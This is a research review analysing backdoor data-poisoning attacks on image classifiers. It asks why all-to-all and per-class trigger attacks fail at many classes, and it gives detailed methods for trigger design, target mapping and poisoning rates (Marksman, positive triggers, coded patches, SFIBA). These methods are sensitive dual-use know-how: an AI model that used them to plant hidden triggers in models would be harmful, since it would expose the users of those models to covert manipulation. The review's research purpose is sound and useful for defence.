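Many all-to-all attacks don't reach the ceiling. Zhu and colleagues ran the patch and blended attacks on CIFAR-10 in both single-target and all-to-all forms, with the same network and the same numbers of poisoned images. In the all-to-all form, the network has to use those images to learn ten links between classes and targets instead of one.

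| Poisoned images | Images per class, all-to-all | Patch, all-to-one ASR (%) | Patch, all-to-all ASR (%) | Blended, all-to-one ASR (%) | Blended, all-to-all ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | about 11 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 50.7 | 9.3 |
| 216 | about 22 | 81.7 | 39.9 | 75.7 | 37.3 |
| 432 | about 43 | 89.2 | 75.5 | 89.5 | 67.5 |

Clean accuracy was about 94% throughout, so the ceiling it sets on ASR can't explain an ASR of 0.9%. The size of the network can't explain it either, because the network learned most of the same mapping from 432 poisoned images. Zhu and colleagues' method of selecting harder images to poison also raised the patch's ASR from 0.9% to 36.6% with the number of poisoned images still at 108.

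Results for the patch on Tiny-ImageNet vary just as much. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), VGG-19, an older 19-layer network, had an all-to-all ASR of 50.74% and a clean accuracy of 54.44%. The corresponding figures in *Neural Polarizer* (2023) are 27.81% and 55.99%. The clean accuracies, which set the ceilings on ASR, are almost equal, so something else must account for most of the difference in ASR.

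### From one target to ten

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, varied the number of targets. They are not the team behind DSA. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white patch as the trigger. For two, five and eight targets, they divided the ten classes at random into that many groups, and for ten targets they used the usual cyclic order. The success rates are averages over five runs.

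A clean model of this kind is 91.7% accurate, according to the paper's extended version (2025). This figure is enough to estimate the ceiling for each number of targets if we assume that the groups are equal in size and that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

| Targets | Estimated ceiling (%) | ASR at 5% poisoning (%) | ASR at 0.2% poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97.4 | 87.8 |
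| 2 | 95.4 | 89.2 | below 72 |
| 5 | 92.6 | 87.6 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 43.8 |

At 5% poisoning, going from one target to ten lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 10.7 points, and the ceiling alone would account for 8.3 of those. Most of the drop comes with the second target, when the network first has to use the image's class. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) reports a similar comparison for the patch, with an ASR of 94.43% for one target and 84.39% for the all-to-all attack, at about 91% clean accuracy.

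At a 0.2% poisoning rate, the loss is 44 points, although the ceiling is the same. This rate gives only 100 poisoned images, or ten per class, compared with 250 per class at 5%. Poisoning more images nearly doubled the attack success rate for ten targets, so the low success rate at 0.2% mostly reflects a shortage of examples.

On Tiny-ImageNet, this shortage occurs at much higher poisoning rates. A rate of 0.5% gives 500 poisoned images across 200 classes, or 2.5 per class, and at that rate neither the ordinary attack nor an improved version by Wang and colleagues implanted the backdoor. An attack with about as few poisoned images per class also failed on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Zhu and colleagues used 27 images, or 2.7 per class, and the patch's all-to-all ASR was 0.69%, almost exactly the 0.67% expected from a network with 94% accuracy that ignores the trigger.

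### Similar classes together, targets far apart

Wang and colleagues' improved attack changes only which classes go to which targets. The attacker trains a surrogate network on clean data, runs triggered pictures through it, and averages the internal features for each class. K-means, a standard clustering method, then groups classes with similar averages. Finally, a matching algorithm gives each group a different target to maximize the total distance between groups and their targets.

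For CIFAR-10 with two targets, the extended version lists a mapping that sends cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and everything else to "dog". With ten targets, all four vehicle classes are mapped to animals, and four of the six animal classes are mapped to vehicles. Frogs and horses have to be mapped to each other because no vehicle classes are left.

The table shows how much this raised ASR, averaged over poisoning rates. The Tiny-ImageNet averages leave out the failed runs at 0.5%.

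| Dataset | Number of targets: gain in ASR (points) | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2: 5.2 | 5: 9.2 | 10: 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10: 25.8 | 50: 17.5 | 100: 5.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20: 22.0 | 100: 14.0 | 200: 6.4 |

Wang and colleagues plotted the Tiny-ImageNet success rates as curves and gave numbers only for these average gains, so it is hard to say exactly how far the improved attack remains below the ceiling.

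The ceiling formula may explain why grouping helps so much. Suppose a Tiny-ImageNet model has 59% accuracy and its classes are split into 20 groups of ten. If the groups are random and mistakes are spread evenly, only about 4.5% of mistakes stay inside the correct group, and the ceiling is about 61%. But real mistakes mostly involve similar classes. If grouping by similarity kept half of the mistakes inside the correct group, the ceiling would rise to about 80%. The figure of half is only illustrative, but the resulting gain is roughly the size Wang and colleagues measured.

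Similar classes also tend to respond to a trigger in the same way. In experiments for *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), the poisoned pictures came from a single source class, but the trigger often sent pictures of similar classes to the target as well. This makes it harder for an attacker to send cats and dogs to different targets than to the same one.

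The ceiling formula doesn't depend on where the targets are, so it can't explain why distant targets help. Wang and colleagues argue that when a source class and its target have overlapping features, the network has trouble separating triggered examples from ordinary ones during training. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is fairly weak. Across all-to-all mappings on CIFAR-10, the correlation between distance and ASR was 0.416, which they describe as not statistically significant.

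The test of the two components on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. With 20 targets, replacing similarity-based groups with random ones lowered the score by 23.84 points, while choosing targets at random lowered it by only 0.83. With 100 targets, each group contained only one class, and choosing targets at random lowered the score by 7.09 points. The 6.4-point gain for 200 targets on Tiny-ImageNet must also come from the choice of targets, since each group there contains only one class.

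### Triggers that cover the picture can get in the way

On Tiny-ImageNet with one target, triggers that cover the whole image often worked better than small patches. But they are at a disadvantage when the network needs to use the image content underneath. In Wang and colleagues' tests with five targets on CIFAR-10, patches reached about 90%, while a blended random pattern and a wave pattern both stayed below 80% at the same poisoning rate.

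Zhu and colleagues' results show the same pattern at their highest poisoning rate. The patch and blended attacks were equally strong with one target, but switching to all-to-all weakened the patch attack by 14 points and the blended attack by 22. At the lowest poisoning rate in the table, though, the blended attack was stronger, perhaps because the network had barely learned to detect the patch.

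One defence provides some further evidence that these backdoors depend on ordinary class recognition. It amplifies some of a network's internal scaling parameters and looks for pictures whose labels don't change. Wang and colleagues found that triggered pictures kept their labels when the backdoor had a single target, but with two or more targets the labels soon changed, much as they do for clean pictures.

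Their pruning results only partly fit the shared-features account. If a backdoor shares its features with the main task, removing channels that are inactive on clean pictures should do little damage to it. As expected, this pruning cut ASR to 1.3% with one target but only to 79.3% with two. With ten targets, however, it cut ASR to 5.8%, which the account doesn't explain.

### A harder task or a full network?

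Better mappings raised ASR with the same network, trigger and number of poisoned images, so the difficulty of the backdoor task clearly matters. The capacity explanation could still hold, because an easier mapping may also use less capacity. This applies particularly to the grouping results, since separating 20 groups of similar classes requires a simpler function than separating 20 random groups.

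Other results are harder to explain this way. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoored models' clean accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of the clean model's with two, five and ten targets, so the backdoor wasn't displacing the main task. On Tiny-ImageNet, Doan and colleagues' ResNet-18 learned 200 class-dependent targets about as well as its clean accuracy allowed, with both the fixed warping trigger and LIRA's optimised one, so a network of this size can represent the mapping.

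The two attacks differ in how many different poisoned examples they supply. The warping attack picks new pictures to alter throughout training, so over hundreds of passes the network trains on most of the training set with the trigger. Wang and colleagues' attacker can poison the data only once, and at a 0.5% poisoning rate the network trains on the same two or three poisoned pictures per class in every pass. Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on poisoned images fell quickly only when there was a single target.

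None of these experiments enlarged the victim network while keeping the mapping and the poison fixed. Wang and colleagues varied the architecture of the attacker's surrogate, which changed ASR by at most 3.28 points, but the victim was always ResNet-18. An experiment that did enlarge the victim would have to account for the limit that clean accuracy places on all-to-all ASR. The four clean architectures that Wu and colleagues tested on Tiny-ImageNet ranged from 44.94% to 76.98% accuracy, so moving from the weakest to the strongest could raise all-to-all ASR by 32 points just because the model classifies more images correctly. Dividing ASR by clean accuracy would help to separate this gain from any effect of extra capacity on the backdoor.

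## Why do attacks with one trigger per class collapse at 200 classes?

Attacks with one trigger per class collapse at 200 classes partly because a fixed poisoning rate leaves each trigger with only a handful of images. The type of trigger, how easily the network can tell the triggers apart, and how much the poisoned images vary during training also seem to matter. A patch attack failed on Tiny-ImageNet even with 50 images per trigger, which was enough on CIFAR-10, so too few images can't be the whole explanation. A hard limit on capacity explains the failures even less well, because an 18-layer network has learned 1,000 separate patches from eight images each.

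### The same 1% gives 50 images, nine or five

Huang and colleagues report the sharpest collapse. They gave each target class its own black-and-white patch in its own position and poisoned 1% of the training images. ASR was 94.71% on CIFAR-10, 23.6% on GTSRB and 0.23% on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from their results table, but their text gives 84.38%, and the version they published in 2025 repeats both numbers. The drop is very large with either figure.

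They attribute the drop to the number of classes, since more classes mean more backdoors to implant at once. But with more classes, each trigger also gets fewer poisoned images. At a 1% poisoning rate, each trigger gets 50 images on CIFAR-10, about nine on GTSRB and five on Tiny-ImageNet. SVHN, which also has ten classes, had about 73 images per trigger and an attack success rate of 99.32%. The success rate therefore tracks the number of images per trigger as closely as the number of classes, and results at a single poisoning rate can't separate their effects.

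### Fifty images work on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny-ImageNet

Higher poisoning rates give a better test. The table combines patch results from Huang and colleagues and from Doan and colleagues, who ran the same kind of attack as a baseline for their own method, Marksman.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Images per trigger | ASR, Huang and colleagues (%) | ASR, Doan and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
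| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 50 | 94.71 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 500 | 99.60 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2,500 | – | 99.0 |
| GTSRB | 1% | 9 | 23.6 | – |
| GTSRB | 10% | 91 | 94.25 | 37.6 |
| GTSRB | 50% | 456 | – | 99.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 5 | 0.23 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 50 | 5.03 | 0.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 250 | – | 95.1 |

GTSRB fits the image-count explanation well. With 91 images per trigger, its 43 patches worked about as well as ten patches did on CIFAR-10 with 50 images each. The explanation doesn't account for Tiny-ImageNet, which also had 50 images per trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, but where the attack success rate was 5.03% in one laboratory and 0.3% in the other.

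Interference between the 200 triggers may not be the cause of the collapse, because a patch can fail on Tiny-ImageNet even when it is the only trigger in the model. In single-target tests by Zhu and colleagues, one patch succeeded only 4.9% of the time on average with 200 poisoned images, four times as many as each patch had here. Small patches may need more examples on this dataset.

The 0.3% result needs particular caution because the patch attack was weak on every dataset in those experiments, so something other than the number of classes must have weakened it. On MNIST, which has ten easy classes, ASR was only 29.8% even though each patch had 600 images at the 10% rate. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a tenth as many images as Doan and colleagues and achieved about twice the ASR.

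Data augmentation is one possible explanation. Doan and colleagues randomly cropped and rotated the training images, and flipped them on every dataset except MNIST, but tested on unaltered images. Augmentation can move or distort a patch, which matters more when the network has to tell many patches apart. The two laboratories may also have used patches of different sizes, and they trained for different numbers of passes through the data (500, except on MNIST, versus 300).

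The choice of trigger also makes a large difference. On Tiny-ImageNet at a 10% rate, Huang and colleagues measured an ASR of 50.40% when they gave each class its own warp instead of its own patch and kept the network and the number of images per trigger the same. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% rate, the order was reversed, and patches reached 94.71% while warps reached 5.62%. Patches therefore aren't always easier to learn than warps, and failure with one kind of trigger is weak evidence of how many triggers of another kind the network could learn.

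### Marksman trains the triggers together with the classifier

Like LIRA, Marksman trains a second network, the generator, to add a faint pattern to each picture. Unlike LIRA's generator, Marksman's also takes the target class as an input. Doan and colleagues limit the change to any pixel to 0.05, or 5% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker controls training, so the generator and the classifier can adapt to each other.

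Write x for a picture, y for its true class, c for the target class, f for the classifier with weights θ, and g for the generator. With ℓ as the classification error, training adjusts the classifier to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x),\,y\bigr)+\alpha\sum_{(x,y),\;c\neq y}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+g(c,x)),\,c\bigr)$$

and adjusts the generator to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y),\;c\neq y}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+g(c,x)),\,c\bigr)-\beta\,\lVert g(c,x)\rVert_2$$

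The last term rewards stronger patterns within the pixel limit, which encourages the generator to spread each trigger over the whole picture.

At each step, the classifier trains on a batch of clean images and images altered by a saved copy of the generator. A working copy of the generator then adjusts to the updated classifier. The working copy replaces the saved one only about once per pass through the data, because training converges slowly when the triggers keep changing.

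When α is 0.8, the formula gives the two tasks nearly equal weight. But Doan and colleagues write in their supplement that an α of 1.0 leaves the classifier unpoisoned, which makes sense only if in practice they multiplied the clean term by α and the backdoor term by 1−α. At α = 0.8, the backdoor task would then have had a quarter of the main task's weight.

On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, Marksman reached an ASR of 99.9% at both 10% and 50% poisoning. Clean accuracy was 57.5% and 57.7%, at most 0.4 points below a clean model's. The attack with 200 patches had failed on the same architecture, but a hard capacity limit would have made Marksman's result impossible.

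One objection is that the attacker controlled the training, and ordinary training on a poisoned dataset might never find suitable weights even though they exist. Doan and colleagues partly addressed this by freezing a trained generator and using it to poison the data for a new classifier. ASR stayed between 99.1% and 100%, even when the new classifier had a different architecture, but they ran this test only on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

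Huang and colleagues had much less success when they reused Marksman's triggers in this way. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 37.52% on CIFAR-10, 32.52% on GTSRB and 4.09% on Tiny-ImageNet. This is probably because the attacker in their experiments poisons a fixed set of images once, so the network sees each image either with a trigger or without one, never both.

In the original Marksman set-up, by their account, the attacker picks new images to poison in every batch, as in the warping attack. At a 10% rate, only about 0.003% of images would stay clean through 100 passes. The network therefore sees almost every image both with and without a trigger, which makes it much easier to learn that the trigger changes the label. "50 images per trigger" means 50 per pass, with different images each time. If Doan and colleagues ran their patch baseline in the same way, a shortage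 of poisoned images is even less likely to explain its 0.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Another objection is that learned triggers may be easier to tell apart than 200 arbitrary patches. The generator can search for patterns that suit the classifier, and it performs part of the attack outside the classifier. A network might therefore have the capacity for 200 learned triggers but not for 200 arbitrary patches.

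Huang and colleagues tried Marksman's triggers on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier and got the target label only 0.63% of the time, so a classifier has to learn them. ResNet-18 has also learned 200 fixed triggers on Tiny-ImageNet. At a 50% poisoning rate, Doan and colleagues measured attack success rates of 99.9% for the warps and 95.1% for the patches, neither of which had been optimised. With half the clean training data gone, clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points with the warps and by more with the patches.

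### An 18-layer network can learn 1,000 random patches

The strongest evidence against a hard limit comes from an experiment that avoids both objections. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) trained ResNet-18 from scratch on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker could only poison the data, and the baseline attack used a random, unoptimised patch for each class. Each patch was a grid of 30 coloured squares, each 8×8 pixels, and covered 3.8% of the image.

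They also tested a version with coded patches. The attacker runs pictures through a surrogate network and reduces its internal features to the 30 directions that best separate the classes. Each class then gets a 30-digit binary code that records whether its average lies above or below the centre in each direction. The patch displays the code as black and white squares, so classes with similar features have similar patches.

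| Poisoned images per class | Random patches, ASR (%) | Coded patches, ASR (%) | Random blended patterns, ASR (%) | Coded blended patterns, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 95.5 | 0.1 | 74.9 |
| 8 | 100 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 92.9 |

With eight images per class, the network learned all 1,000 random patches. Its clean accuracy was 69.43%, slightly above the 68.49% of a clean model, so the backdoors did not measurably reduce accuracy on the main task. The same kind of network, differing only in its smaller output layer, failed to learn 200 patches on Tiny-ImageNet from 50 images each.

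The comparison also rules out any universal minimum number of images per trigger. The ImageNet attack succeeded even though each patch appeared in only 0.0006% of the training images, while each Tiny-ImageNet patch appeared in 0.05%, a share about 80 times as large. Larger patches, larger images and a different training schedule may all have helped the ImageNet attack.

The random patches failed almost completely with five images per class and succeeded completely with eight. Schneider and colleagues found that the network learned them only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit. They warn that early stopping, which ends training once accuracy stops improving, can prevent the backdoor from forming. The success rate may therefore be near chance because training ended too soon or the patches had too few examples, even if the network could have represented them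 all.

Coded patches needed far fewer images because their parts recur. Two images per class are very few for learning 1,000 unrelated patterns, but each of the 2,000 poisoned images provides an example of all 30 squares, so the network can learn what each square indicates and combine them. However, 30 binary digits weren't enough to distinguish every class reliably, and ASR levelled off below 96%.

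Schneider and colleagues tested this sharing by poisoning one image in each of 100 classes and adding more poisoned images to the other 900. ASR on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%. In a separate test with 4,600 poisoned images in total, ASR was still 67.72% when the additional poisoned images went to only 100 other classes. Random patches showed no such effect. The number of images per trigger is therefore a poor measure of how much the network can learn about a trigger that shares parts with others.

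### Some triggers are too much alike

An attacker with one trigger per class has to make the triggers distinct from one another as well as noticeable. Suppose the triggers were 3×3 patches of black and white pixels, all in the same place, which allows only 512 patterns. If the attacker picked 200 of them at random, each would differ from three or four others, on average, by a single pixel.

The grids of 30 squares allow triggers to differ much more from each other. Even if every square is black or white, only about two of the nearly half a million pairs in a random set of 1,000 grids would differ in three squares or fewer. Each square is also 64 pixels in size. Placing small patches in different positions also helps keep triggers distinct, though cropping and flipping can make the positions overlap.

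ASR can be low when triggers are too similar, as in an older attack called One-to-N, which selects the target by varying only the intensity of one patch. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that One-to-N's ASR was 60.8% on CIFAR-10, 14.0% on GTSRB and 11.6% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives One-to-N's poisoning rate as 20%, which would be about 180 images per trigger on GTSRB. Huang's team got an ASR of 94.25% on GTSRB from half as many images, using patches that differed in position and pattern.

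The SFIBA attack is designed to keep the triggers apart by giving each class a small block of the image and one of the three colour channels. Each block has a gap around it as wide as the block, so shifts during augmentation are less likely to move one trigger onto another. The trigger patterns run horizontally in one block and vertically in its neighbours. On ImageNet100, each block is 12×12 pixels in a 256×256 image, so a trigger occupies 0.22% of the image.

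The attacker needs no control over training. Yin and colleagues reached 99.75% on GTSRB by poisoning 3% of the data, about 27 images per trigger. On ImageNet100, they reached 99.24% with 2.5% poisoning and a pretrained ResNet-18. Turning off augmentation raised this only to 99.58%, which suggests that the spacing works.

Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the spacing, because the tests that remove one component at a time leave the gaps in place. Removing the horizontal and vertical rule on CIFAR-10 lowered average ASR by only 1.3 points, but ten classes leave plenty of room between triggers anyway. Yin and colleagues also argue mathematically that a trigger moved to a new position won't activate the original backdoor. They model the network as a simple form of kernel regression and assume equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, so the argument only loosely supports the claim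 at a 2.5% poisoning rate.

Random variation doesn't always make triggers distinct enough. In FFCBA, Yin and colleagues took two strong clean-label attacks designed for one target, Narcissus and COMBAT, and generated a trigger for each class by changing the random seed. The average attack success rate was 11.13% for Narcissus and 15.3% for COMBAT. They argue that the resulting noise patterns were too similar across classes and too inconsistent within each class.

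### Triggers can build on features the model already uses

A patch in the corner has nothing to do with what a cat or a truck looks like, so the network has to learn to link it to the target class entirely from poisoned images. Huang and colleagues designed "positive triggers", which already push a clean classifier towards the target class.

The attacker trains a classifier on clean data and leaves it fixed. For a dog picture with the target "cat", the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that increase the fixed classifier's score for "cat", again with a limit of 0.05 per pixel. The attacker labels some altered pictures with their targets and puts them in the training set. At test time, the attacker uses the same classifier to make a trigger for any picture and any target.

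These are the results on Tiny-ImageNet, where a clean model reached 59.02% accuracy:

| Trigger for each class | ASR at 1% poisoning (%) | ASR at 10% poisoning (%) | Clean accuracy at 10% poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.23 | 5.03 | 53.28 |
| Warp | 0.36 | 50.40 | 54.48 |
| Marksman's trigger, reused | 0.68 | 4.09 | 55.86 |
| Positive trigger | 22.23 | 63.52 | 57.84 |

With five poisoned images per target, positive triggers raised ASR from near chance to 22.23%. With 50, ASR reached 63.52%, which is 41.29 points higher. The running text gives the gain as 51.29 points, probably a misprint, since the other changes in that passage match the tables.

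The accuracy figures don't fit the capacity explanation well. If the two tasks competed for a fixed amount of capacity, the network that learned the most of the backdoor task should have lost the most accuracy. That was the network with positive triggers, and it lost the least. The network with patches lost 5.7 points of accuracy even though it had barely learned them. A likely reason is that when a network can't detect the patch, the poisoned pictures amount to 10,000 mislabelled training examples.

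A high success rate with positive triggers doesn't prove a backdoor exists. The triggers are made in the same way as adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a picture, computed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such perturbations can work on a model that nobody has poisoned. Huang and colleagues therefore tried positive triggers on a clean 18-layer network and on one trained with 1% poisoning, apparently using CIFAR-10. They made the triggers using each of four different networks as the fixed classifier.

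| Network that made the triggers | ASR on clean model (%) | ASR on poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89 | 81.57 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80 | 84.06 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 75.52 | 96.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.36 | 96.82 |

The success rate on the clean model measures the ordinary adversarial effect, and the increase after poisoning, which averages 34.35 points, measures what the backdoor adds. In most rows, the clean model's success rate is more than half of the final rate.

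The paper doesn't report this test for Tiny-ImageNet, so part of the 22.23% may be an ordinary adversarial effect. But that effect shouldn't depend much on the poisoning rate, because the attacker makes the triggers the same way at 1% and 10%. Most of the 41-point gain should therefore come from the backdoor.

The FFCBA study includes a similar check with 100 classes. Yin and colleagues trained a generator to produce patterns containing strong features of each target class, using ResNet-18 as a stand-in for the victim model. On clean VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 networks, the patterns produced the intended label 29.72% and 27.28% of the time. After 0.4% poisoning with correct labels, the rates were 99.34% and 99.46%, so the backdoor accounts for about 70 percentage points of the success rate.

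If their ImageNet100 has the usual 1,280 or so images per class, this attack used about five poisoned images per trigger, as did the patch attacks that failed on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison is uneven because the victim models in the FFCBA tests started from pretrained weights. Still, it shows that five images per trigger can be enough when the trigger resembles something the network already recognises.

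Neither the number of classes nor the number of images predicts how well clean-label attacks work. Huang and colleagues poisoned half the training data without changing any labels. Patches reached success rates of 23.51% on CIFAR-10, 0.03% on GTSRB and 9.52% on Tiny-ImageNet. GTSRB has far fewer classes than Tiny-ImageNet and had more images per trigger, yet patches did worse on it, as did positive triggers (42.89% against 55.57%). This may be because networks classify traffic signs almost perfectly from the sign alone, so learning the trigger would improve their predictions little.

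### Nobody has varied the classes alone

None of these studies varied the number of classes while keeping the number of poisoned images per trigger fixed. The closest is a second experiment by Schneider and colleagues, who used subsets of a larger version of ImageNet and a 101-layer network. They kept the total at 12,000 poisoned images, so each trigger had fewer as the number of classes rose.

| Classes | Poisoned images per class | Random patches, ASR (%) | Coded patches, ASR (%) |
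|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 99.98 | 99.73 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.03 | 91.75 |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.02 | 47.31 |

The attack with random patches collapsed between 2,000 and 4,000 classes, but the number of images per trigger also fell from six to three. Keeping six images per trigger would have taken 24,000 poisoned images for 4,000 classes and 36,000 for 6,000 classes. The network with 2,000 classes learned its patches from six images each, while a smaller network with 1,000 classes mostly failed with five. This suggests that the number of images per trigger matters more than the number of classes, but the larger network's size may also have helped.

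A better-controlled experiment would draw random subsets of 10, 50, 100 and 200 classes from Tiny-ImageNet and give every trigger 50 poisoned images. Each class has 500 training images, so the poisoning rate would stay at 10%. The image size, patch design, augmentation and number of training epochs would also stay the same. If ASR hardly changed with the number of classes, the collapse in the published results would have to come from other differences between the datasets.

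If the attack success rate fell as classes were added, the experimenter could repeat the runs with wider networks and, separately, with more poisoned images per trigger. If the rate recovered only with wider networks, that would favour the capacity explanation. Adding classes also makes the main task harder, so the experiment also needs runs with all 200 classes but only a few different triggers per model, such as ten.

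## Do several triggers in one model crowd each other out?

Several triggers can usually share one model without crowding each other out. Ten very different triggers worked almost perfectly in one ResNet-18, and three trigger phrases worked as well together in a language model as they did alone. Triggers interfere when they look alike but have different targets, and training on a new trigger can erase an old one. Neither effect means the network has run out of capacity. Two older studies found that even a few triggers suppress each other, and their results are harder to explain.

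### Ten triggers in one dataset

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test on images in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, using ten triggers from earlier attacks. Four change a small part of the picture or start from a small patch: a single pixel, the BadNets patch, Trojan (a pattern optimised to activate chosen neurons) and Adv (an adversarially altered version of the BadNets patch). The others include the blended pattern, a wave, a photo filter, the warping trigger and Dynamic, which uses a generator network to make a different pattern for each picture.

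In parallel poisoning, each trigger gets an equal share of the poisoned images, and the network trains on all of them at once. This simulates independent attackers who contaminate the same dataset. In sequential poisoning, each attacker continues training the previous attacker's model.

Li and colleagues tested parallel poisoning on CIFAR-10 with four networks, training ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 from scratch and fine-tuning two pretrained vision transformers. The ten triggers either shared one target, all followed the all-to-all rule, or had randomly chosen targets. For the random setting, the paper's formula draws a random label for each poisoned picture. Several triggers reached 99% success, which would be impossible with labels drawn that way, so each trigger must have kept a single target.

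| Poisoned images per trigger | Shared target, mean ASR (%) | All-to-all, mean ASR (%) | Random targets, mean ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 98.50 | 88.04 | 86.40 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 82.93 | 38.43 | 65.67 |
| 25 (0.05%) | 63.99 | 15.39 | 41.16 |
| 10 (0.02%) | 33.25 | 2.97 | 23.28 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 96% in every row. With 500 images each, the triggers coexisted well. The all-to-all figure is lower partly because the model must recognise each picture's true class, a requirement that also limits a single trigger.

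With ten images per trigger, most of the backdoors failed. When the triggers shared a target, Dynamic reached 90.28% and the blended pattern 52.38%, but the warping trigger reached only 5.43% and the photo filter 2.43%. Under the all-to-all rule, ten images provide only one example per source class on average, and no trigger reached 10%.

### Would the weak triggers have failed alone?

Li and colleagues attribute the failures at low rates to the weakness of the triggers, not to interference between them. The spread between triggers fits that explanation, but it would also fit a competition in which Dynamic wins and the photo filter loses. To separate the two, an experimenter has to train each trigger alone with the same number of poisoned images, n, and compare:

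$$\text{interference}(n)=\text{ASR}_{\text{alone}}(n)-\text{ASR}_{\text{together}}(n)$$

Training a model with the photo filter as its only trigger, again with ten images, would show whether the other nine triggers suppressed it. They did if the filter reached, say, 60% alone, but not if it still reached only about 2%. Without that run, a fall in ASR from 500 images to ten does not show crowding, because a lone trigger also weakens when it has fewer examples.

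They trained each trigger alone, but only on ResNet-18 with a shared target and a 10% poisoning rate. Each trigger therefore had 5,000 images when trained alone, ten times as many as when trained with the others. Mean ASR was 97.96% alone and 97.95% together, and clean accuracy was 93.11% alone and 92.88% together. The wave pattern had a higher ASR when trained with the others (99.56%) than alone (92.34%).

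The triggers tested alone had the advantage in this comparison, so the tie is good evidence that ten triggers with 500 images each don't crowd each other out. However, Li and colleagues report no single-trigger runs at the low rates where triggers failed, or for all-to-all and random targets.

Results from other laboratories are a poor substitute, but they don't suggest crowding either. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a patch that was the only trigger had an all-to-all ASR below 1% even with 108 images. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the patch shared the network with nine other triggers and reached 28.25% with 25 images and 65.50% with 50. Half of Li and colleagues' networks started from pretrained weights, which may have helped. All ten triggers also used the same mapping from classes to targets, so the patch could have benefited from the other triggers' examples.

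### Larger pictures and a wider gap between networks

Li and colleagues repeated the parallel attack on 20 ImageNet classes, using 26,000 training images and five triggers: the BadNets patch, Trojan, the blended pattern, the wave and the photo filter. If the poisoned images were split equally, each trigger had about 520 at a total poisoning rate of 10% and 52 at 1%. The table gives the mean ASR over the five triggers.

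| Targets | Total poisoning rate | ResNet-50, mean ASR (%) | ViT-Base, mean ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 10% | 73.3 | 86.8 |
| All-to-all | 10% | 42.0 | 78.6 |
| Random | 10% | 72.2 | 87.8 |
| Shared | 1% | 30.8 | 46.9 |
| All-to-all | 1% | 8.5 | 25.1 |
| Random | 1% | 30.7 | 61.3 |

ViT-Base, the larger of the two vision transformers, did better in every row, as the capacity explanation predicts. But it also started from pretrained weights and reached about 94% clean accuracy, compared with 76% to 80% for ResNet-50. Better recognition of ordinary pictures accounts for only part of the all-to-all gap, because dividing ASR by clean accuracy at the 10% rate still gives 56% for ResNet-50 and 84% for ViT-Base.

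Li and colleagues trained both ResNet-18 and the much smaller MobileNet-V2 from scratch on CIFAR-10, so their results allow a comparison of model sizes without pretraining. With ten all-to-all triggers at 1% each, mean ASR was 85.9% for MobileNet-V2 and 78.5% for ResNet-18. MobileNet-V2's rate is still higher when both are divided by clean accuracy (92% against 87%).

One weak trigger lowers the ImageNet averages. With a shared target and 10% poisoning, Trojan reached 18.6% on ResNet-50 and 43.9% on ViT-Base, while the blended pattern reached 92.4% and 99.7%. At 1% poisoning, still with a shared target, the patch and Trojan both stayed below 10%, while the full-image patterns ranged from 38.2% to 91.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that larger images make full-image triggers easier to learn.

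Individual figures need some caution. At the 1% rate on ViT-Base, the patch reached 9.3% with a shared target and 70.3% with a random one, although the trigger and the amount of poison were the same. Capacity can't explain why sending triggers to different targets makes the patch so much more effective. The difference may come from the choice of target class or from chance variation between runs.

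### Look-alike triggers help or harm each other

Similar triggers can activate each other's backdoors. In the sequential experiments, Li and colleagues found that the Trojan trigger activated the Dynamic backdoor in 93.66% of cases, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor in 79.18%. An optimisation procedure produces both triggers, and they suspect that the resulting pixel patterns have similar distributions. A network trained to respond to one may therefore respond to the other without separate training.

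When similar triggers share a target, training on examples of one also helps the network learn the others, which benefits the attacker. Ten triggers with one target may therefore use less of the network's capacity than ten separate backdoors would. When similar triggers have different targets, the network has to learn to distinguish them.

On CIFAR-10, the patch and Adv triggers reached 100% and 99.75% with a shared target and 500 images each. With random targets, they reached only 51.61% and 41.76%, while six of the other eight triggers stayed above 95%.

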